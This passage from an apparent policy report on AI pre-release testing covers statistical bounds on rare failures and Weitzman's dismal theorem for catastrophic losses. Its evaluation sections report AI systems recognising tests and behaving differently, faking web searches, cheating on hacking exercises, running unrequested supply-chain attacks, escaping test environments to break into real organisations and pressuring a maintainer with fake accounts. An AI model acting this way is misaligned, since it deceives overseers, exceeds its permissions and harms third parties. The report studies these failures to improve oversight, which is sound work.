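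The forecasts would have to be accurate at such low probabilities, and that is very hard to check. Abaluck himself finds that the best AI forecasters are now about as good as the median member of the public, but still worse than superforecasters. He measures this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose one forecaster puts p at 0.1%, which would lead the regulator to allow an untested release, and another puts it at 2%, which would lead the regulator to require a test. If no catastrophe happens, their scores differ by only 0.0004. The gap between GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the AI models Abaluck compares, is nearly 40 times as large.

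Abaluck would therefore check the forecasting models on more frequent events, such as security incidents short of a disaster, and use superforecasters alongside them until the models are as accurate. He also worries that developers or their models might hide information from the forecasters, and says that his scheme shouldn't replace adversarial testing.

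## What a passed test shows about rare catastrophic failures

The running example assumes a detection rate of 20%. The true rate depends partly on how many times testers can try a system, because a catastrophic failure may be too rare to show up in a limited number of tries. It also depends on whether the system behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use.

### Three divided by n

Suppose each use of a system has the same small chance q of a dangerous failure, independently of the others. The chance that n trials in a row show no failure is

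(1 − q)^n.

After n trials without a failure, testers can reject, at 95% confidence, every failure probability q that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. Setting the probability of a clean run to 0.05 gives an upper bound on q of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. A thousand clean trials therefore give a bound of about 0.3%. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million clean trials, or about 4.7 million trials if one of them fails.

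According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a typical evaluation uses hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million means 1,000 failures daily.

Most failures do little damage. But if a single failure would cause a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe over N uses is about Nq. To lower the bound on that chance to 1%, the breakeven probability in the running example, testers would need 300N trials without a failure, which is 300 times the number of times the public will use the system.

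Evaluators therefore rarely rely on sampling alone. If experts spend weeks trying to get a model to explain how to make a pathogen and it can't, they have good reason to think it won't do so for anyone else. But this reasoning works only for dangers that require an ability the model lacks.

### Kinds of failure nobody has seen

Testers can often fix a failure once they have seen it, so they worry more about kinds of failure they haven't seen. In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate how common these are, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. As *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) explains, the Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next case will be of a new kind as the share of cases so far whose kind has appeared exactly once.

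If testers run 1,000 sessions and 30 of them contain a kind of failure that no other session shows, they can estimate that 3% of future sessions will show a new kind of failure. This is because each of those 30 sessions would have shown a new kind of failure to testers who had seen only the other 999. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to situations that testers have seen, but too few times to rely on.

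The usual error bounds for this estimate assume that testers fix the number of sessions in advance. In practice, testers check results as they arrive and stop when the results look good enough, so they can easily stop during a lucky stretch. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure that remains valid however testers decide when to stop. It certifies that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session is below a chosen threshold, with at most a 5% chance of certifying this too early.

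The procedure works like a gambler betting that new kinds of failure have become rare. In a simple version with a threshold of 1%:

1. The gambler starts with $1 and bets on every session.
2. If a session shows no new kind of failure, the money grows by 1%. If it does show one, the gambler loses 99% of the money.
3. Testers stop when the money reaches $20.

If the true chance of a new kind is 1% or more, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler has at most a 1-in-20 chance of *ever* reaching $20. This limit holds no matter when testers stop, so they can check as often as they like. If no new kinds appear, the money reaches $20 after about 300 sessions, which matches the 3/n rule. A single new kind adds about 460 clean sessions to that total.

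The full procedure averages over many bet sizes and starting times, so a burst of early discoveries weakens the result less. It also assumes that the chance of finding a new kind never rises, since each discovery leaves fewer to find. This assumption holds only while the system and its use stay the same.

Li and colleagues tried the procedure on SWE-Chat, a collection of real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. They sorted the failures into 538 kinds and drew sessions at random from 4,961. On average, the procedure needed 3,045 sessions to certify that fewer than one session in ten would bring a new kind of failure. Using a cheaper AI model to label most of the sessions cut the careful checks needed to 896 but raised the sessions needed to 8,943.

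That result is useful to a company deciding whether a coding assistant is ready. Such methods are still far from certifying catastrophe rates, since one in ten is 100,000 times one in a million. The guarantee also depends on what testers count as a new kind. If they treat every data leak as the same kind, a leak of weapon designs won't count as new once the agent has leaked a password.

### Forecasting from smaller samples

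Testers can learn more from each query by sending it many times. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI developer Anthropic, measure the probability that a query produces the harmful behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. A query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 looks safe in almost any test, but if users send it 10,000 times, the behaviour has a 63% chance of occurring at least once.

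The researchers found that −log(−log e), where e is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of n. They fit the line to the ten highest values in a test and extend it to a larger number of queries. In one comparison, they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a wider set of worst-query forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten, and 34% of all the forecasts in that set were too low.

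The method worked for forecasts covering up to a thousand times as many queries as were tested, so a million test queries might support a forecast for a billion, about a day's use of a popular model. To forecast beyond that, the regulator would have to assume that the linear trend continues.

Newer methods direct the search towards failures and then correct for having done so:

- *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates on inputs that tend to cause errors. It estimated error rates between 0.01% and 0.1% with a relative standard error of about 1%.
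- Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, spend more of their sampling on half-written answers that seem likely to end in the failure. They identify these from the model's internal workings.
- Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, break a rare event into a series of more common ones. If each of five steps towards severe behaviour has a 10% chance given the one before, the last has a chance of 1 in 100,000. They needed as few as 200 trials, but the severe behaviour was an overlong or repetitive answer.

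With these methods, it takes much less effort to measure a failure that testers can already define and score. They help less with a catastrophe nobody has imagined. Eshra and colleagues also warn that their probabilities apply to artificially generated prompts and don't estimate how often a failure will occur in real use.

OpenAI has tried to make the test resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real conversations with an earlier model and have the new model write the next reply. They count the failures to forecast how common each kind will be after release, then compare the forecasts with the actual rates. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each failure would stay as common as before.

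The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and later found 35.2, or 21 times as many. They also note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million; the chance of seeing it would be about 10%.

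### What the bounds leave out

All these methods estimate how often a failure occurs, not how much damage it does. Suppose a test shows that new kinds of failure will occur no more than 1,000 times a year. If each destroys a database worth $10,000, the yearly loss is at most $10 million. If one of them is the catastrophe in the running example, the loss is $1 trillion. The test results could be identical in both cases. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, sampling can't bound the expected cost of unseen failures if an event too rare to detect can do unlimited harm.

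The bounds also apply only to the conditions of the test. People may use a system differently after its release, for example because it has new tools or because they trust it with more important work. If testers know how use will change, they can correct for it by giving some sessions more weight. If one type of session makes up 1% of the test but 10% of real use, each session of that type would count ten times. But weighting cannot correct for a type of use that the test left out.

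Deliberate misuse is worse, because an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random. If one prompt in a million makes the model give dangerous instructions, ordinary users may hardly ever find it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. An attacker can also repeat a prompt that rarely works. With a 1-in-10,000 chance of success each time, 30,000 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. Jones and colleagues' forecasts for misuse assume that attackers don't adapt to the model's answers.

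Later changes to the model can invalidate the results. If a company trains the model further or removes its safeguards, three million clean trials of the original provide little evidence about the new version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model it released in September, acknowledges more generally that seeing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

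### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell when someone is testing it might behave well only during tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether records of conversations came from tests or real use. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three large American developers scored higher than its predecessors.

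Ordinary test suites are even easier to recognize as tests. In Williams and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of records from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It often relied on obvious clues, such as questions worded like an exam. Replies to real conversations looked much less like tests, which is a strong argument for using them in testing.

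Suppose, as a worst case, that a dangerous model recognises 99% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Of three million clean trials, only 30,000 would provide evidence, and the bound on its failure rate would rise from one in a million to one in 10,000. If it recognised every test, a pass would show nothing about how it behaves elsewhere.

Researchers disagree about how often models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, in which a model acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed its reasoning about being tested and less often when they added such reasoning. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' statements about being tested had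 little effect on what they did. The same paper reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. That was probably right, since a pass would have been hard to interpret.

A model that recognises a test can also look worse than it is, if it does something harmful because it thinks nobody real will suffer. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an Anthropic model that had attacked real people during a test. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think it is in a simulation.

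### What evaluators have found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has found clearly dangerous behaviour before a release. It tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulated environment with some of its safeguards switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, though nobody had asked it to. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none.

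OpenAI's own simulation of ordinary work gave much more reassuring results. It flagged 34 serious cases for Astra in 54,218 tasks, about one in 1,600, compared with 73 for Sol (Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*). By that measure, Astra, the newer model, was about twice as safe as Sol, but in AISI's test it was nearly five times as likely to attack. The two results are compatible, because a model can behave better on most tasks and worse in a few unusual situations. For catastrophes, the unusual situations matter more, so a mandate that required only tests of typical use would miss many of them. Earlier incidents gave AISI some idea of where to look, and it calls finding entirely new kinds of failure an unsolved problem.

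Evaluators also struggle to keep their tests difficult enough. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A typical run cost $168. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the model a better starting position than AISI intended (Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026)). Even so, a test that the strongest models always solve shows only the minimum they are capable of. If every new model gets the top score, a regulator can't use the test to decide which one to stop.

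Cheating also makes scores harder to interpret, because it can make a model seem more capable than it is. In another AISI study, all five models broke the rules of hacking exercises, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs (The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*).

Finding a danger doesn't always keep a model off the market. OpenAI concluded from its own tests that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety policy, then released it with additional safeguards. This is as good as stopping a dangerous system, and keeps the benefits, but only if the safeguards hold. Otherwise, the test has found the danger without preventing it. OpenAI suspended the launch of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because existing safeguards might not be sufficient for future models, according to a brief report in Italian, Punto Informatico's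 *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*.

Some problems are found only after release. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, had early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025 but tested the security of the released version. It found two flaws that could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using, and its combined attack worked about half the time, as OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes.

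### When the test does the damage

Tests of dangerous abilities can cause harm, especially if evaluators switch off a model's safeguards to see what it can do. Agents that had broken out of one of OpenAI's internal evaluations hacked Hugging Face in July. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three in which models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic blamed badly configured test environments.

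AISI had a similar incident when it ran one hacking exercise 122 times. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations (AISI). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 recorded actions. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. The programmer Simon Willison found the result entirely unsurprising, given that access and the missing safeguards.

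A regulator should add the expected damage from testing to the mandate's cost. If a test had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing the $1 trillion catastrophe, it would add $100 million to that cost and raise the breakeven probability from 1% to 1.05%. A 1-in-1,000 chance would raise it to 1.5%. Evaluators have so far reported nothing close to a loss of that size, but the test environment has to contain more as models become more capable.

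However, only the danger that a mandate would add to existing testing counts against it. Developers already run such tests voluntarily, and the Hugging Face attack came from one of them. A mandate that also required testers to isolate the model from the internet could reduce the total danger.

### A range for the detection rate

Nobody has measured the detection rate directly, because there is no collection of systems known to cause catastrophes. A regulator can still estimate a rough range by splitting the rate into the chance that evaluators look for the right kind of danger, the chance that they then find it, and the chance that the regulator stops the system.

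A pessimistic estimate of the detection rate is 5%. It assumes that evaluators look for the right danger half the time and find it in only 20% of those cases, because models recognise the tests, and that the regulator acts on half of the findings. An optimistic estimate is 40%. It assumes that evaluators look for the right danger two-thirds of the time and find it in 80% of those cases, and that the regulator acts on three-quarters of the findings. These inputs are judgements, but the evidence makes it hard to defend a rate close to 100%. The rate could be near zero if developers only have to test and report, or if a dangerous model reliably hides its behaviour.

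The next table applies the breakeven formula across this range, with C at $2 billion and L at $1 trillion. It leaves out false alarms and damage from testing.

| Detection rate r | Breakeven probability p* | Values of p at which testing beats both free release and a ban |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | None |
| 10% | 2% | None |
| 20% | 1% | 1% to 2.2% |
| 40% | 0.5% | 0.5% to 2.9% |

The breakeven probability therefore varies by a factor of eight, and all of its values fall within the regulator's range of 0.1% to 5% for p.

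Under the same assumptions, a pass should reassure the regulator only a little. With the pessimistic assumptions, the test catches 10% of catastrophic systems, so a pass lowers p from 1% to about 0.9%. With the optimistic ones, it catches 53%, and a pass lowers p to just under 0.5%.

Experiments in which evaluators look for planted dangers could narrow the range, but small experiments would leave a lot of doubt. If evaluators caught 8 of 20 planted dangers, the 95% confidence interval for the share they catch would run from about 19% to 64%. Planted dangers may also be easier to find than natural ones, which would make even that range too optimistic.

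## Whether an unbounded tail makes expected loss infinite

The running example caps the loss from a catastrophe at $1 trillion. Without a cap, the expected-value calculation might have no answer, because some distributions have an infinite average even though every loss in them is finite.

### How an average can be infinite

Suppose every catastrophe costs at least $100 billion, and the chance that one costs more than x is

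($100 billion / x)^a.

This is a power law, also called a Pareto distribution. The exponent a determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. If a is 1, a loss ten times as large is a tenth as likely, so catastrophes costing between $1 trillion and $10 trillion add as much to the average loss as those costing between $10 trillion and $100 trillion. The table shows what each range adds, in billions of dollars.

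| Size of loss | a = 1/2 | a = 1 | a = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion to $1 trillion | 216 | 230 | 205 |
| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 684 | 230 | 65 |
| $10 trillion to $100 trillion | 2,162 | 230 | 21 |
| $100 trillion to $1,000 trillion | 6,838 | 230 | 6 |
| Average with no upper limit | Infinite | Infinite | 300 |

With a tail exponent of 1 or less, the additions never shrink, so the expected loss is infinite. Each observed loss would still be finite, and an insurer who recorded such catastrophes would see a finite average that jumped upwards whenever a record loss arrived.

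Economists call a tail "fat" if its probabilities fall more slowly than exponentially, and "thin" otherwise. All three columns have fat tails, but only two have infinite averages. Martin Weitzman's *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011) fits a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution to the same estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Both give a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C of warming if the concentration doubles. For at least 10°C, the fat-tailed distribution gives 1.4% and the thin-tailed one less than one in a million. Weitzman describes the result as a race between how fast probabilities fall and how fast damage rises.

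### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Weitzman had already shown that damage can grow faster than its probability falls, even when people start with a thin-tailed distribution and learn from data in a standard way. He called this result the "dismal theorem". His subject was the climate, but he included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of other possible catastrophes.

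Set today's consumption at 1, and let C be consumption about two centuries from now, after subtracting all damage. Weitzman starts with a utility function that economists use widely:

U(C) = C^(1 − η) / (1 − η).

At consumption C, marginal utility (the benefit of a little extra consumption) is C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk and is commonly set to 2. At that value, a little extra consumption is worth 10,000 times as much to someone living on 1% of today's consumption as to someone living at today's level.

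Weitzman asks how much consumption society would give up now for one extra unit that is certain to arrive in the future. Leaving out discounting, that price is the average of C^(−η) over everything that might happen. If the logarithm of C follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a known spread (standard deviation) s, the price is

exp(η²s² / 2).

With η at 2, it is about 7 units when s is 1, 3,000 when s is 2, and 66 million when s is 3. These amounts are finite but rise extremely fast with s.

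Now suppose people don't know s and have to estimate it from n observations. Before seeing any data, they give each value of s a weight proportional to 1/s^k, where a higher k means more confidence that s is small. A wide bell curve spreads its probability thinly, so for large s each observation multiplies the weight by roughly 1/s. After n observations, the weight on a large s is proportional to 1/s^(n + k).

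The expected price is the average of exp(η²s² / 2) with these weights. If η is 2 and n + k is 30, raising s from 1 to 10 cuts the weight by a factor of about 10^30 but raises the price by a factor of about 10^86. The average is infinite because the exponential eventually outgrows any fixed power of s. More data would make n larger, but the average would still be infinite.

Averaging over s turns the bell curve into a Student's t-distribution, which looks similar in the middle but has fat tails. Weitzman proves that the result also holds for other distributions, even one with a definite worst case if people have to learn from data how bad that worst case is.

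Weitzman concluded that expected values can depend mainly on the part of the distribution that people know least about. He didn't recommend that society give up almost everything for a little guaranteed consumption in the future, which is what an infinite price would mean if taken literally.

### A lower limit on consumption

The infinite expected loss comes from consumption levels too low for anyone to survive. When n + k is 30, η is 2 and the data have a modest spread, marginal utility overtakes the falling probabilities only when consumption is below one-millionth of today's level.

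Weitzman therefore sets a floor, D (for "death"), below which consumption can't fall. He ties it to the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of dying. If λ is that value as a multiple of a person's consumption, then

D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η − 1)).

With η at 2, the floor is 1 / (1 + λ) of today's consumption. Weitzman takes 100 as a rough value of λ for one person, which puts the floor at about 1%. He suggests λ should be much higher when the loss is civilisation. A λ of 1,000 puts the floor at about 0.1%.

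In the theorem's exact form, the price grows without limit as λ does. The price is finite for any fixed λ, but it can be very sensitive to which λ is chosen. Lowering the consumption floor from 1% to 0.1% raises the highest possible marginal utility from about 10,000 to about 1 million. If consumption has a 0.1% chance of falling to or below the higher floor and a 0.02% chance of falling to or below the lower one, those cases alone contribute 10 to the price with the higher floor and 200 with the lower.

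Weitzman also gives an example of what society would pay to avoid a single life-ending catastrophe. With η at 2 and a probability q of catastrophe, the share of consumption it would give up is

qλ / (1 + qλ).

| Probability of catastrophe | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 | λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.5% | 33% | 83% | 98% |

His own example, the 83% figure, has no fat tail, only one outcome with a known probability, so the figure is high entirely because of how much people are assumed to value survival. No market or survey shows what λ should be for a whole civilisation.

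### How fat the tail has to be

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. He developed the argument in a 2010 draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*.

He distinguishes weak from strong "tail dominance" using the example of a building code for an earthquake zone. Planners might keep houses 100 metres from a fault if they consider only earthquakes likely to happen once a century. Under weak dominance, the safe distance grows as they add rarer earthquakes but eventually settles. Under strong dominance, it keeps growing, from 200 metres to 400 to 1,000, as they add ever rarer ones, so there is no best distance. The dismal theorem is a case of strong dominance.

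Nordhaus shows that a fat tail isn't enough to cause strong dominance. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a fraction c of today's level is proportional to c^κ. If κ is 3, each further tenfold fall in consumption is 1,000 times less likely. If η is 2, each such fall multiplies marginal utility by only 100, so worse cases add less and less to expected marginal utility. If η is 4, each fall multiplies marginal utility by 10,000, and its expected value is infinite. Strong dominance therefore requires η to be at least κ.

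Weitzman's version avoids this condition because his fat tail applies to the *logarithm* of consumption. A drop from one ten-billionth of today's consumption to one hundred-billionth is only a 10% step on a logarithmic scale, so the probability may fall by only a third while marginal utility rises 100-fold. Any positive η then gives an infinite price. Whether consumption behaves like this is an empirical question, and nobody has data from near those levels.

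Nordhaus collected ten-year changes in output per person for 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and fitted a power law to falls of more than about 15%, which gave an exponent of 4.2. For falls of more than 70%, the exponent was about 2.4, with a wide margin of error. He concluded that the tail wasn't fat enough to make expected loss infinite, since with an exponent of 3, that would require η to be at least 4, more than economists normally observe.

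That conclusion seems too optimistic. The draft estimates the exponent from cumulative probabilities but applies a condition meant for probability densities, so its threshold for η is too high by one. With an exponent of 2.4, the average would be infinite for any η of 2.4 or above. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck 2010) puts the usual range for η at 1.5 to 4. National disasters are also a doubtful guide to global ones, because a ruined country can still get trade and aid from the rest of the world.

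Nordhaus's point about policy is stronger. The theorem doesn't include policies, and an infinite expected loss matters to a decision only if the decision changes that loss. If governments couldn't deflect the very largest asteroids, those asteroids would be irrelevant to how much governments should spend on deflecting smaller ones. Similarly, if the AI systems behind the worst catastrophes always passed their tests, mandatory testing would prevent only a finite expected loss.

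### Putting a limit on marginal utility

Critics have also objected to the utility function. Nordhaus imagines that deflecting an asteroid would cost $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's original function, if the asteroid would reduce consumption to zero, society should pay this amount whether the probability of impact is one in 10 billion or one in 10^1,000,000. No society behaves this way, and it's hard to see why one should.

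Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, argues that marginal utility should be very large near zero consumption but not infinite. If it stops rising at some point as consumption falls, its average is finite however fat the tail is, so we can rule out the infinity without any evidence about the tail.

He illustrates this with a simple model in which warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1 / (1 + T). He compares a thin-tailed (exponential) distribution of warming with a fat-tailed (Pareto) one, both of which give about a 10% chance of 4.5°C or more. The table uses his formulas, with η at 2, to calculate expected marginal utility if marginal utility stops rising once consumption falls to a given level. The 1% and 0.1% rows use Weitzman's two floors.

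| Consumption at which marginal utility stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 17% of today's | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 9% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 6% | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 1% | 13.0 | 63 |
| 0.1% | 13.0 | 298 |
| Never | 13 | Infinite |

In the first row, the *thin* tail gives the higher value, and so the stronger case for spending, because it makes moderately severe warming more likely. Raising the average warming in the thin-tailed distribution from 2°C to 3°C, to match the fat-tailed one, would increase its uncapped value from 13 to 25. Pindyck concludes that a small but significant chance of a terrible outcome can justify expensive precautions whatever the shape of the tail. He adds that spending to avoid one catastrophe leaves less money for avoiding others. Society might be willing to pay 10% of its income to avoid each of 12 catastrophes considered separately, but it can't pay 120% to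 avoid them all.

The table also supports Weitzman. With a thin tail, a modeller can set the limit anywhere below about 9% and get nearly the same answer, but with a fat tail, moving the limit from 6% to 0.1% multiplies the answer by more than 17. Pindyck shows that the infinite expected loss depends on an implausible assumption, but his remedy requires someone to choose the limit.

Kenneth Arrow and Marcel Priebsch also studied bounded utility functions. If utility has a lowest possible value, the expected loss of utility must be finite, just as the average of exam marks between 0 and 100 must be. Marginal utility can still be unlimited. When η is one-half, for example, utility at zero consumption is zero, but marginal utility there is infinite. Weitzman's price can therefore be infinite even though the expected loss is finite, and the loss is what matters to a regulator deciding whether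 to prevent a catastrophe.

John Horowitz and Andreas Lange questioned whether an infinite price for insurance implies unlimited spending. Once society has bought a guaranteed 1% of today's consumption, future consumption can't fall below that level, and with η at 2, marginal utility can't exceed 10,000 times its level today. The infinite price therefore applies only to the first small amount of insurance, and the best total amount to buy is finite. This is a good answer to the claim that society should spend everything, but it depends on a guarantee that no test of an AI system provides.

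### What Weitzman answered

None of these critics found an error in the proof. Horowitz and Lange refute the most extreme reading of it, Nordhaus narrows the range of cases it covers, and Pindyck rejects one of its premises.

In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman accepted that changing the utility function or cutting off the tail easily removes the infinity. He argued that this leaves a large finite number that depends on "obscure details" of how the change is made. He also pointed out that Nordhaus uses the same type of utility function in his own climate model. If that function can't be trusted in extreme cases, the model's reassuring results can't be either.

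Weitzman thought the burden of proof should fall on anyone who assumes a thin tail. If a policymaker gives a 50% chance each to one expert's fat-tailed model and another's thin-tailed model, the policymaker should lean towards the fat-tailed advice, because wrongly rejecting it would do much more harm than wrongly following it. With the table's values for a 1% floor, 63 and 13, the average is 38, which is proportionally much closer to 63. But one sufficiently alarming model can dominate this average, just as one estimate can dominate the mean of several experts' estimates.

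Some critics replied that society could wait and change course if things began to go badly. Weitzman answered that the climate reacts too slowly for that, since about 35% of any added carbon dioxide remains in the air after a century. Changing course would also come too late for an AI model once its developer has published the weights.

Weitzman also conceded in his 2011 article that fat tails have little effect on climate policy unless extreme warming does extreme damage. In the standard model he criticised, warming of 10°C reduces output by only 19%. Spread over two centuries, that loss is equivalent to cutting annual growth from 2% to 1.9%, which is too small to decide policy under any plausible tail.

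### Whether the premises hold for AI

Weitzman judged possible catastrophes by how much people know about them, from data (n) or from general principles (k). Asteroids score well on data because astronomers have studied their orbits and how often they hit the Earth. He thought genetically modified crops scored fairly well on principles, since evolution has already tried a great many genetic combinations and few of those that failed would thrive in the wild.

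Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, and no established theory sets an upper limit on the damage an AI system could do. Nordhaus used 400,000 years of ice-core data to argue that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by no more than about 12°C, but AI regulators have no comparable data.

This makes the theorem relevant, but it doesn't establish that the tail is fat. Weitzman's derivation requires repeated observations of one process whose spread is unknown. With no catastrophes to observe, n is zero, and the tail is exactly as fat or as thin as the regulator assumed at the start. Weitzman acknowledges that the average would stay finite if the starting weights fell fast enough as s grows.

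Weitzman says that fat tails are much less worrying when a danger can reach only a small part of what society has. A cyberattack on one country's banks could be ruinous, but its reach is limited. An engineered pandemic or an AI system that escaped human control might affect everyone, and only such catastrophes come close to the unlimited exposure his theorem assumes.

### Extinction as the largest loss

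Extinction might supply the missing limit, because a catastrophe can't kill more people than there are. At the running example's $10 million per death, losing all 8 billion people would cost $80,000 trillion, or 80,000 times the example's cap. (That price per death comes from what people pay to avoid small risks, so the total makes sense only when multiplied by a small probability.)

With this limit, every power law in the first table has a finite average. It is about $179 trillion if the exponent is 1/2, $1.5 trillion if it is 1, and $0.3 trillion if it is 3/2. But these averages differ by a factor of about 600, and no data on AI catastrophes can show which exponent is right.

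The exponent matters less if a catastrophe, once begun, is fairly likely to cause extinction. With an exponent of 1/2, which gives the fattest of the three tails, about one catastrophe in 900 would kill everyone. If the true share were 1%, those cases would add $800 trillion to the average loss, far more than all smaller catastrophes add in any of the three distributions. A regulator worried about extinction would therefore do better to ask how often a catastrophe would kill everyone than to argue about the shape of the tail below that point.

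Extinction may not be the worst outcome, however. Nordhaus mentions "robotic enslavement" as a possible tail event, and people who survived in lasting misery might be worse off than if they had died. But the loss to people alive today would be finite if there is a limit to how bad one life can be.

The limit is much less certain if future generations count. If 100 million people would otherwise be born every year, and each life is valued at $10 million, extinction costs a further $1,000 trillion for every year that humanity would have lasted. Discounted at 2% a year, the total is $50,000 trillion, which is less than the loss from the deaths of everyone now alive. Without discounting, the total depends on how long humanity would otherwise survive, which nobody knows.

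The average can become infinite again here, much as in Weitzman's theorem. If other dangers give humanity a constant chance h of dying out each year, its expected lifespan is 1/h years, or 1,000 years if h is 0.1%. But if h is equally likely to be anything between zero and 1%, the average of 1/h is infinite, because values of h very close to zero give enormously long futures. A firm upper limit on humanity's lifespan makes the average finite. With a limit of a billion years, it is only about 1,700 years, though other probability distributions for h would give a much longer average.

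Discounting at any constant positive rate also keeps this total finite, because the loss in each year is limited. It doesn't make the expected loss finite in Weitzman's theorem, where the expected loss in a single future period is already infinite. Many philosophers reject discounting future lives merely because they come later, so a regulator who relies on discounting to get a finite answer is taking an ethical position.

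The economist Antony Millner argues that the welfare functions climate economists normally use are poorly suited to catastrophes that change the size of the population. He shows that standard ways of combining individual preferences can lead society to treat a catastrophe as infinitely bad even when every person's utility is bounded. He proposes an alternative, drawn from population ethics, that gives catastrophes less weight. Limiting how much one person can lose therefore doesn't necessarily limit how much society can lose, which also depends on whose lives count and how they are added up.

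## What unbounded tails do to each decision rule

An infinite expected loss would push most of the decision rules to extreme answers. Breakeven analysis is the simplest example, because the breakeven probability, p* = C / (rL), falls to zero as the expected loss L grows without limit. Any mandate that stops even a few of the worst catastrophes then passes, whatever it costs. A $2 billion test that stops half of all catastrophic systems and a $500 billion test that stops one in a million would both have a p* of zero, so p* can't help a regulator choose between them.

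The upper breakeven point, above which a ban beats testing, also falls to zero. A regulator who uses an infinite expected loss to justify a test therefore has a stronger argument for banning the release than for testing it.

The other rules behave similarly. The next table assumes that p is between 0.1% and 5% and that a ban prevents the catastrophe.

| Rule | Mandate or untested release? | If a ban is also possible |
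|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value at a best guess | Tie, because both are minus infinity | Ban |
| Worst expected loss | Tie | Ban |
| Hurwicz | Tie | Ban |
| Minimax regret | Mandate, at any price | Ban, because the regret of both other options is infinite |
| Unanimity | Mandate, at any price | Ban |
| Maximin | Neither has a worst outcome | Ban |

The two rows that favour the mandate rely on comparing the options one catastrophe at a time and counting only the harm the test prevents, because subtracting one infinite total from another would give no answer. The unanimity result also depends on pmin being above zero. If the regulator lowered it from 0.1% to exactly zero, the mandate would do worse than the status quo at that one probability, and the status quo would stay in place.

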